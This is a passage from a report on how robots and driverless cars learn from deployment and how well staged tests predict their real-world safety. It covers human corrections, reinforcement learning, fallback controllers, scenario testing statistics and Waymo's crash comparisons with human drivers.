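Most robot models begin by imitating people. An operator controls the robot through a task many times, and the model learns to produce similar movements from similar camera images. But a skilled operator rarely gets the robot into difficulty, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover.

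Small errors can then add up quickly. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and the model makes an error on one step in 1,000. If each error leaves the robot in an unfamiliar position from which it never recovers, it will spend about 19 of the 200 steps off course on average. If it can recover within five steps, it will spend only about one step off course. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of steps off course for a robot that never recovers, but only doubles it for one that does.

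DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a method from 2011 that teaches recovery:

1. Train the model on human demonstrations.
2. Let the model control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask an expert what the robot should have done in those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

In the version now common on physical robots, a person watches and takes control when the robot goes wrong, and the model learns from what the person does. A safety driver's interventions could supply the same kind of data.

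*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a large experiment in which operators corrected AgiBot robots on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. The robots succeeded 36.3% of the time on average with demonstrations alone, and 81.0% with corrections. But corrections collected on just one robot sometimes made the model worse on the harder tasks, possibly because it learned the habits of one operator and the quirks of one machine. Adding more robots stopped helping after a point, perhaps because there were not enough people to watch them all.

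Amin and colleagues also point out that taking control disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. On a street, a correction may also come too late to protect a person standing next to the robot, because somebody must first notice that the robot is going wrong.

### Reinforcement learning on physical robots

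In reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. It can therefore learn from failures as well as successes, and can become better at the task than the people who first taught it.

Recap uses a simple reward. Each time step costs one point, success costs nothing more, and failure costs a large penalty. A critic learns to estimate how many steps remain before success. The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the critic expected:

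advantage = rewards over the next few steps + estimate afterwards − estimate before

If the critic predicts 60 more steps, and ten steps later predicts only 40, the robot has saved ten steps and the advantage is +10. The engineers label each action's advantage as positive or negative, train the model on all the actions, and then prompt it to produce positive ones. They automatically label human corrections as positive.

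Amin and colleagues tested Recap on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. On espresso and the more varied laundry, adding data from the robots' own work more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Progress on box assembly was less steady. Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human interventions, and output per hour fell after the first round before doubling after the second. In another test, the robot tended to fold a shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any corrections, brought its success rate to 97%. This is fairly good evidence for the basic claim of permissionless iteration, that a developer can find a fault and remove it through training.

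What a robot learns also depends on its reward. Recap's reward covers success and speed, which is reasonable for a robot folding shirts at a table. A delivery robot with the same reward would learn to squeeze past pedestrians rather than wait, unless its developer thought to penalise that. Developers still have to anticipate harms when robots learn from deployment, because someone has to decide what counts as a failure.

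Physical robots have learned from deployment for years. Google's fleet of office robots, which learned to sort waste, was an early example outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues describe that work as reinforcement learning for a single task, whereas they aim to improve one general model across many tasks.

People still do a lot of work in these systems. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* needed no further corrections after its early stage, because the model learned from the robots' own successes. But operators still judged every attempt, reset the objects and watched for danger. Amin and colleagues also relied on people to label results and reset scenes. On a street, people cannot reset the scene, and often nobody is there to judge whether the robot succeeded.

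### Giving a trusted controller the power to override

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and some errors hurt people. One response is to pair the learning model with a simpler controller that does not learn and can take over. Cai, Mao and Lebiere built such a system, CogRun, for a four-legged robot that learns while it operates, using only its onboard computer (*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, 2026).

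The engineers define a set of safe states. In the forest trials, the robot had to stay at least 1.2 metres from any obstacle and keep its body between 15 and 45 centimetres high. The learning model controls the robot while it is within these limits. If the robot leaves them, the fixed controller takes over until it is back within them. The learning model also trains on what the fixed controller did, so the fixed controller should have to take over less often.

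Over 20 consecutive trips along a forest path, CogRun had no falls or collisions and completed 19 trips. Three rival systems each had nine or ten falls and collisions. Those rivals also had backup controllers, so a backup does not by itself make online learning safe. But 20 trips is a small sample. A robot that fell or collided on one trip in seven, on average, would still have about a 5% chance of making 20 trips without doing either.

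The arrangement works less well on a pavement. The fixed controller can protect only against dangers that engineers have described and sensors can detect. A robot can keep 1.2 metres from every obstacle in a forest, but on a busy pavement, where people may also run towards it, it would break that rule constantly. Stopping each time might block the wheelchair user.

### Trying an update before keeping it

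Another safeguard is to treat each retrained model as a candidate that may be worse than the old one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with a system called Robo-COP in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026). A language model plans each task, chooses between scripted movements and a learned model that controls the arm, and records what worked. Other software splits each attempt into skills and saves the successful ones, so a good grasp can become training data even if the robot later drops the object.

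A controller decides when there is enough useful data to retrain. Robo-COP then tries the retrained model on real attempts, with the old model and scripted movements as fallbacks. It adopts the new model only if overall success has not fallen by more than a set margin, skills approved earlier have not become much worse, and the skills that the training targeted meet expectations. After the trial, it marks old notes such as "avoid using the learned grasp" as unverified, because they may no longer be true.

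The researchers gave a physical robot arm 50 attempts to learn each of three tasks, then 20 test attempts per task. For comparison, they ran the same system with the learned model frozen.

| Task | What Robo-COP did | Success with frozen model | Success with Robo-COP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a pot's lid and contents | Retrained and adopted the update | 35% | 70% |
| Move a cup and tape | Retrained and rejected the update | 40% | 40% |
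| Move mustard and carrots | Never retrained | 40% | 40% |

Successes on the first task doubled from 7 to 14. If the update had made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The third task supports the decision to wait, because success was only 20% when the researchers forced an update and used it without any check.

The system was also tested on ten simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 64.8% with a frozen model, 65.8% when it retrained on a fixed schedule and used every update, and 73.8% with Robo-COP's checks, which rejected 5 of 12 candidate updates. Retraining on deployment data without checking the results therefore raised the average by only one percentage point.

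Unlike shadow running, these checks let the candidate model control the robot, so engineers can see the consequences of its actions. But they also expose people nearby to a model that may well fail the check. With kitchen objects on a table, the result is a few dropped cups. A fallback may take over only after something has already gone wrong, so on a street a developer would want to reject most bad candidates by other means first.

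### How much of the improvement came from deployment

The strongest result for robots learning from their own experience comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience*. After the operators' corrections, robots practised on their own, and average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The researchers measured this on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 attempts per task. Practice added about 16 percentage points, compared with about 45 from the corrections, but it had less room to improve and eliminated most of the remaining failures.

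Wang and colleagues measured the gains from existing data and new data separately. On four long tasks, such as making tea and packing shoes, a model trained on demonstrations scored 0.68 out of 1, with partial credit for completing some of the steps. Reinforcement learning on data the company already had raised the score to 0.79. New data from four hours of work by the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours, raised it to 0.91. Roughly half the gain therefore required no new deployment.

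How much robots improve from deployment data depends on how engineers use it. In one test from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 16 robots practised packing phones, starting from a success rate of 79.2%. The full method, which searches for successful attempts that resemble recent failures and trains on them more heavily, raised the rate to 86.7%. Without that search, the rate fell to 64.2%.

Fleet size also matters. Practice with eight robots made the model worse at packing phones and assembling stools, while with 96 robots packing reached 98.3%. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the variety or the quantity of data helped more. Either way, a city that approves a pilot of eight robots should not assume the robots will improve, though the pilot may still reveal faults that engineers can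 fix by other means.

Robo-COP's simulated results also give some reason to be cautious about crediting deployment data. It beat the frozen system by 11.3 points on the six tasks where it adopted an update. But it also beat the frozen system by 5.5 points on the four tasks where it kept the original model, so its notes, or luck, may explain a good part of the 11.3-point gain. On the tasks that the original model could already do alone, it did worse than the frozen system, scoring 80.0% against 89.3%.

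All these robots started with models already trained on a great deal of other data. Physical Intelligence's model, for instance, had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Better starting models and more simulated practice might have produced some of the same gains, but these experiments don't show how much.

In most of this research, "deployment" means robots working at tables with staff nearby, which is closer to staged testing than to live deployment as this report defines them. This is a more basic problem for supporters of early deployment, because the experiments show that physical practice is valuable but not that strangers have to be present for it. A company could rent a warehouse, build a mock pavement and pay people, including wheelchair users, to move around in it.

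The case for practising in public therefore rests on the unforeseen problems Wildavsky had in mind. These are rare almost by definition, which makes them hard to learn from. The fleet of 96 robots recorded 9,834 attempts at a single task in one day, whereas a small delivery fleet might take years to meet one unusual situation that many times. Live deployment is probably better at revealing such problems than at providing enough practice with them. Once engineers know about a problem, they can often stage it hundreds of times and train the robot in those staged conditions.

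### Deploying early to collect data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed deploying conventionally engineered robots first and gathering data from their work. This has a safety advantage because engineers can inspect the rules they wrote and keep them as a fallback when a learned model takes over. But the data would cover only the situations that the engineered robot got into. A learned model will make different mistakes and end up in different situations, which is the problem DAgger was designed to solve. It would therefore still need its own practice.

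*Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026) makes a similar argument from a commercial point of view. Evan Beard runs Standard Bots, an American robot maker with more than 300 robots at customers including NASA and Lockheed Martin. He wants to start with narrow jobs that robots can already do, then move gradually to more variable ones. Customers pay for the work while the company collects data. He thinks the most valuable data shows what happens when a robot fails and a person steps in. Beard has an obvious interest in this strategy, but it shows that a company can deploy early without starting among the public. Standard Bots concentrates on manufacturing and logistics, so most of the people near its robots are presumably workers whose employers can train them.

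The Norwegian-American company 1X chose a less controlled setting, the home. In October 2025 it opened orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid. Eric Jang of 1X called it "early for its time" and told buyers, "There will be mistakes. We will quickly learn from them". *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a sympathetic blog essay, describes NEO spending five minutes trying to load three items into a dishwasher. When the robot cannot do a chore, a remote operator can take control and demonstrate it, which also produces training data. The essay predicts that homes will supply the variety of data that laboratories lack.

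The essay also discusses several objections. Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, argues that robots need data about touch and force, which many companies do not collect. Another critic notes that every household has its own dishes that must not go in the dishwasher, so no amount of general training will cover them all. The author replies that the remote operator can teach each robot its household's habits. That seems plausible, but it depends on people correcting the robot, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* found that corrections from a single robot could make a model worse.

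1X was at least open about selling an unfinished product, and buyers can decide whether to accept that, but their children and visitors have not made that choice. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and has soft coverings, which should limit the harm it can do.

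## How well laboratory, track and simulator tests predict behaviour in public

So far, staged tests look fairly good at comparing robots and catching faults that engineers know to look for. They are much worse at predicting how often a robot will fail in use.

### What goes into a staged test

Testers first outline a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of the robot. They then set ranges for details such as the pedestrian's speed and distance, and pick exact values that a simulator or a track crew can reproduce. One outline has endless exact versions, so testers can run only a sample of them.

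Testers also need to know how often each type of situation occurs in use, because a fault in a common situation causes more failures than the same fault in a rare one. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, express this as a sum over every type of situation the robot could meet:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of encounters of that type × failure rate in that type)

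A plain pass rate ignores those shares. Estimating them takes records from real streets, and they change when, for example, roadworks begin.

Finally, testers need a pass criterion. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers calculate the limit by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of those collisions, and they can add a safety margin. This in effect applies a positive risk balance to one kind of fault.

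The standard also requires evidence about dangerous situations that nobody has identified yet, and recommends gathering it by exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this driving and found none that could fully replace it.

### How a robot can pass 99% of its tests and still fail often

Suppose a delivery robot passes 99% of the scenarios on a test list, and the list covers 90% of the encounters it will have on the pavement. The other 10% involve queues at bus stops or bins on collection day, which nobody thought to include, and the robot fails in a fifth of these encounters.

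| Type of situation | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the list | 90% | 1% | 9 |
| Missing from the list | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| All situations | 100% | 2.9% | 29 |

The robot fails about three times as often in public as in tests. If it has 30 encounters per delivery, it will fail nearly once each time. Even if its engineers raised the test score to 100%, it would still fail in 20 of every 1,000 public encounters.

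The calculation also assumes that the 1% of failures are spread evenly over the listed situations. Suppose the robot passes 99 of 100 scenarios every time and always fails the last one. The failure will hardly ever matter if that scenario is a person climbing out of a manhole, but if it is overtaking a slow pedestrian, and one encounter in 20 involves this, that scenario alone will cause 50 failures per 1,000 encounters.

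### No rule for when to stop

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing has no sound rule for when to stop and no measure of the remaining risk. Developers often track coverage, which is how much of the range of possible scenarios they have tried, but the figure depends on how they divide up that range. A team that sorts walking speeds into five bands will reach full coverage much sooner than a team that tests the same robot with 50. Even full coverage doesn't give the probability of a crash.

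They also show that targeted scenarios do not always find the faults that matter most. In an invented example that follows their reasoning, one team tests 100 types of situation 100 times each, while another runs the robot through 10,000 encounters as they naturally occur.

| Fault | Chance that the list misses it | Chance that natural encounters miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appears half the time, in a situation that makes up 1 encounter in 10,000 | Almost zero | 61% |
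| Appears once in 1,000 times, in a situation that makes up 1 encounter in 5 | 90% | 14% |

The fault in the common situation causes four times as many failures in use, and the list would probably miss it. But natural encounters do not have to involve the public, since a simulator can also generate situations about as often as they occur on real roads.

### The University of Michigan's assessment

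*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment that combines a list of scenarios with simulated natural traffic. The team, led from the University of Michigan, designed it so that an outside body could apply it without access to a car's software.

The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test:

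1. The testers choose basic skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in.
2. They use recordings of human driving to find realistic speeds and distances. For cutting in, they had 11,701 examples.
3. They grade each possible case by difficulty. A cut-in is harder if the car must brake more sharply than human drivers usually do. They leave out trivial and impossible cases, and sample the hard ones most densely.
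4. They run each case three times. One collision fails the skill, and failing one skill fails the whole test.

The team aims for 95% confidence that a car which passes has the skill. This assumes that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar cases. That seems reasonable for conventional software, but learned models can behave differently after small changes in their input.

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate over whole trips through simulated traffic. The team first checked that its simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan, at 2.93 crashes per million miles against 3.00. Because crashes are so rare, the simulator then makes the most threatening nearby vehicle behave dangerously far more often than a real driver would. The testers correct for this by weighting each trip:

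weight = probability of the trip in normal traffic ÷ probability of the trip in the test

If vehicles run red lights 1,000 times as often in the test as in real life, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation. It passed 6 of 14 skills, including following a car, obeying traffic lights and stopping for pedestrians at marked crossings. It failed these eight:

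| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a marked crossing | 33 | 79% |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 51 | 71% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Respond to a vehicle joining a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32% |
| Join a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
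| Turn left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

A test list that included pedestrians only at marked crossings would have given Autoware a perfect score on pedestrians.

Over about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware crashed roughly once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The true rate could well be higher, because the researchers gave the software the exact position of every object, which removed any perception errors.

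The simulated traffic also revealed faults that nobody had listed. For example, the car sometimes got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle was in a particular position beside it. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. Engineers can therefore find some unforeseen faults without exposing the public to them, which weakens Thierer's and Wildavsky's argument for learning in use. But the simulator can only combine the kinds of vehicle, pedestrian and road that its designers built into it.

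On a closed track, the team tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of its supervised driving software, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a car can safely drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with a vehicle turning left and five with a child crossing away from a marked crossing. Autoware had done badly at both skills. But ten cases are so few that a car that hit the dummy in one case out of four would still pass them all about 6% of the time. In simulation, the team had used 132 cases for the same two skills and run each three times. The team presents the track work as showing that the method is feasible, not as a full assessment of the Tesla.

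A car that passed the full assessment would probably be competent at these manoeuvres in daylight and good weather, on roads with a 30 mph limit. The 14 skills cover crash types that made up 63% of crashes in the surrounding county, so the types behind the other 37% would remain untested. A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. Autoware's results are enough to keep it off public roads, and the tests put nobody at risk.

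Liu and colleagues also cite a study that found over 90% of crashes involving automated cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, it is better to start by testing ordinary skills than bizarre cases.

### How developers decide to release

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who work on automated driving at nine companies in six countries. The companies generally start with simulation, then add the car's real computers and sensors, and later test whole vehicles on tracks and public roads. They return to earlier stages when the software changes.

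Developers choose a test setting based on what they want to find out. A simulator may be good enough to check how a car plans a lane change but poor at reproducing shadows and reflections. One engineer described models behaving differently after the team compressed them to run on a vehicle's computer, so the version that goes on the road may not behave quite like the one that passed an early test.

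Companies decide whether to release using a combination of requirements they set beforehand, collision and intervention counts, scenario coverage and distance driven. One engineer described releasing in phases, each with a mileage target. When these figures did not show whether they had tested enough, some interviewees relied on experience, and time and money also limited how much they tested. No interviewee reported a generally effective way to define "safe enough" or to reproduce occasional failures.

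The sample was only nine people, and the researchers already knew seven of them or had worked with their companies. The researchers also relied on what these people told them and did not inspect the tests. Still, experienced engineers at nine companies are unlikely to have all overlooked an accepted rule for when to stop testing. A law that requires robots to "pass testing" therefore leaves the hardest decision to whoever chooses the tests and the pass mark.

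### Comparing staged results with physical and live ones

The most direct way to check a staged test is to run the same robot both in the test and in the setting it is meant to predict. Hickok (2026) did this in *SO-101 Bench* with five systems that control a cheap robot arm. Each system tried to move household objects in 45 arrangements, once in a simulator and once on a physical arm.

All five failed more often on the physical arm than in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap. It arose partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model put a single object in the bin on 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 physical ones.

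The simulator ranked the five systems in the same order as the physical arm, although the bottom two were only one success apart on the arm and could easily have swapped places. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also supports using simulators for comparison. It used 20 matched starting positions per task and found strong correlations between simulated and physical results, with slightly higher scores in simulation. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 on tasks with soft objects. However, the error in the failure rate can be large even when the correlation is high, as in Hickok's experiment, where the correlation was 0.90.

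Simulator rankings can also be unreliable. Hickok cites a study with 1,115 physical trials in which the ranking from SIMPLER, a well-known simulator, agreed only weakly with the ranking from the physical trials.

A city also cannot subtract a fixed amount from simulated scores, because simulators sometimes underestimate how well a robot performs. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a model called π0 stacked dishes successfully in every physical trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives a better correction by running many simulated trials and repeating a smaller number physically. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials, but in 50 physical repeats its success rate is 20 points lower than in the matching simulations. The corrected estimate is 60%. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from having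 only 50 physical trials, so more simulation would barely reduce it.

In 2021 and 2022, Google and its sister company Everyday Robots ran waste-sorting robots, which they trained mainly in laboratory "robot classrooms", and sent 23 of them to three working office buildings. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the researchers set up similar scenes in both places, success was almost identical, at 92.7% in the classroom and 93% in the offices.

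Sorting what office workers had thrown away was harder. The robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two periods when the pandemic kept offices quiet, and by 39% when more people returned. They encountered overflowing bins, spilled liquids and boxes too large to grip. The results suggest that the variety of waste was a bigger problem than the unfamiliar location, although these percentages are not directly comparable with the classroom scores, which count objects rather than weight. Homes probably vary even more than offices.

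The table gives failure rates, so lower is better.

| System | Staged result | Physical or live result | Is the pair comparable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm with a language model agent and Galaxea 0.5 | Simulator: 16% (7 of 45) | Physical arm: 36% (16 of 45) | Yes |
| Arm with Galaxea 0.5 alone | Simulator: 33% (15 of 45) | Physical arm: 47% (21 of 45) | Yes |
| Arm with GR00T N1.7 | Simulator: 44% (20 of 45) | Physical arm: 76% (34 of 45) | Yes |
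| Arm with π0.5 | Simulator: 51% (23 of 45) | Physical arm: 82% (37 of 45) | Yes |
| Arm with MolmoAct2 | Simulator: 76% (34 of 45) | Physical arm: 84% (38 of 45) | Yes |
| π0 stacking dishes | Simulator: 66% (rate only) | Physical robot: 0% (rate only) | Yes, but the precision is unclear |
| Waste sorter, arranged scenes | Classroom: 7.3% (rate only) | Offices: 7% (one waste station in each of three buildings) | Yes, but both were staged |
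| Waste sorter, real waste | Classroom: 16% of misplaced objects, in hard scenes (360 attempts) | Offices: 61% of misplaced weight left (277 station visits) | No, objects against weight |
| Autoware | Simulator: one crash per 330 miles (about 3,500 laps) | Closed track: several kinds of crash, no rate | No |
| Tesla Model 3 | Closed track: 0% (0 of 10) | Public road: no matched figure | No |

Only the office waste study involved members of the public going about their day. The physical arms were in a staged setting, so these pairs measure the gap between simulation and hardware, not between a test and a street. A comparison between closed track and public road, which a city would most want, is missing. Companies could help to provide it, but one of Song and colleagues' interviewees said companies rarely share comparable results.

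### Searching for failures instead of following a list

Testers can check a fixed list of points they have chosen, or run an adaptive search, which uses early results to decide where to test next. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a two-stage adaptive search for testing robot arms that pick up and place objects.

In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 simulated attempts with a Franka arm, spread evenly over eight conditions such as the object's weight, how slippery it was and the number of obstacles. The second stage added 10,000 attempts under combinations of these conditions where the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. These attempts are the most informative, because testers learn little from repeating cases that the robot almost always passes or fails. Both stages, plus 10,000 attempts with a second type of arm, took under 14 hours in total on one computer.

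The result is a map of the conditions under which success changes to failure. An operator could use it to set the limits of an operational design domain, for example by excluding objects that are both heavy and slippery. A list of passes and failures would not show where to set those limits.

Kim used the results to build a model that predicts failures, and the measured benefit was modest. Given a failed and a successful attempt, the model assigned the higher risk to the failure 75.4% of the time with first-stage data and 78.0% with data from both stages. Some of that gain may come from having twice as much data rather than from targeting the tests. The search also covered only the eight conditions Kim chose, and the arm followed a scripted program. An arm controlled by a learned model may have a much less regular boundary between success and failure.

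Kim ran seven learned models on a fixed list of 68 simulated industrial scenarios. All seven models failed every scenario, while the scripted program passed them all. One of the models, a version of GR00T N1.6, had succeeded 97.65% of the time in LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator, but the objects, table layouts and cameras also differed. The result is a good reason to distrust a benchmark score from another setting, but it doesn't measure the gap between simulation and the physical world, because both tests were simulated.

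### Faults that tests miss, and faults that use misses

Staged tests work best on known hazards that testers can reproduce, such as a child running into a robot's path. They also work well for checking that a software update has not brought back an old fault. They are worse at catching failures caused by a physical detail that nobody thought to copy, such as the weight of a bin, or by a situation missing from both the test list and the simulator.

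Testing one robot at a time also misses faults that involve a whole operation, such as the overload of Waymo's remote staff in the San Francisco power cut. *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* (Ando, 2026) proposes evaluating the robot together with its site, the people who work with it and the arrangements for overseeing it. A company could test for some of these faults before launch by sending its remote staff many simulated requests at once.

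Live deployment would eventually expose many of the faults that tests miss, but this can take a very long time. Zhao and colleagues cite research on large IBM software systems which found that over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. If a robot's software contained 1,000 such faults, they would cause about two failures a year in a pilot of ten robots running day and night, and fixing the two faults responsible would leave 998. A fleet of 4,000 robots would expose about 550 of the faults in its first year, each by failing in public.

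## Crash rates of driverless cars and how many miles a safety claim needs

Staged tests are poor predictors of how often a car will crash in use, so the most direct evidence of safety comes from counting crashes over the miles driverless cars have driven. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have many fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets, but not enough to settle whether they kill fewer people. Other American companies publish too little data for outsiders to do the same calculation.

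### How far a car must drive without killing anyone

Suppose a company's cars have driven n miles without a death. If their true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

miles = −ln(0.05) / rate ≈ 3 / rate

After that many miles without a death, either the cars' death rate is below the chosen rate or the company has had luck that had at most a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

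Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the rule to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 (more exactly 2.996) by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The latest American rate is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, for the first half of 2026, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. That rate raises the requirement to 294 million miles. But half-year figures can mislead. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates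 in 2025* (2026). The full-year rate gives a requirement of 272 million miles.

The rule works only if nobody dies, and a car that is 80% safer than human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Once deaths occur, a safety claim requires many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference, and a study of that length would still have only a 50% chance of detecting it. They concluded that developers cannot "simply drive their way to safety" before release.

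### Why injuries give an answer sooner

The required distance is inversely proportional to the rate, so more frequent outcomes need fewer miles. The crash rates below are the human benchmarks that Waymo uses for the streets where its cars drive, and the death rate is the national one for 2025.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
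| Crash in which an airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |

A company with a modest fleet can therefore learn within months whether its cars injure people as often as human drivers do. But minor crashes are only indirect evidence about fatal ones. A car might avoid most minor collisions by braking promptly in ordinary traffic, yet drive at full speed into an unusual object it fails to recognise.

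### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver behind the wheel) through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes.

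| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are few, but they are informative because 58 would be expected at the human rate. The 95% interval for the cars' true average over this distance runs from 0.62 to 8.8 serious crashes. If the average were 0.62, the chance of three or more would be 2.5%, and if it were 8.8, the chance of three or fewer would also be 2.5%. Dividing the interval by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

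Waymo's previous update, which covered 220.6 million miles to March 2026, also reported three serious crashes, against about 50 expected. The same calculation gave a reduction of 82% to 99%. The cars apparently drove another 50.7 million miles after that without a serious crash, though some serious crashes may not have been classified yet. Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks the severity as unknown if it has not obtained the report in time. Even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 77% to 96%.

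Koopman worries that driverless taxis could protect their passengers while endangering people on foot. So far this has not happened with Waymo, at least for injuries. With seven pedestrian crashes against 93, the reduction is probably between 85% and 97%. Crash counts miss dangerous behaviour that injures nobody, however, such as driving past stopped school buses.

### How Waymo adjusts the human benchmark

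Crash rates vary a lot between streets, and a taxi service goes where its customers are. If people in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, the city average is three. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five. If the fleet's own rate is one, it is 67% below the city average and 80% below the adjusted benchmark.

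Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each area into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its cars drive there. The effect is probably largest in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Benchmarks also change between updates. For example, Austin's fell from 3.35 to 3.25 between March and June, perhaps partly because the service had spread to different streets.

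The second adjustment is for crashes not reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68. It doesn't correct its own count, because its cars record nearly every contact and it must report injuries. The national estimate may be wrong for particular cities, but even without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo applies no correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

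Counting human drivers' crashes instead of the vehicles involved can also distort these figures. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is based on how many of its own vehicles crash, so the human rate has to count vehicles as well. American police-reported crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles each, so dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

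*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo staff, describes the method, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage. The method does not correct for every difference between Waymo's driving and human driving. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the human mileage data does not include the time of day. The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, in cities without much snow. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), also by Waymo researchers, provides benchmarks for freeways, but the company says its cars have not yet driven enough freeway miles to use them.

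### What the total hides about each release

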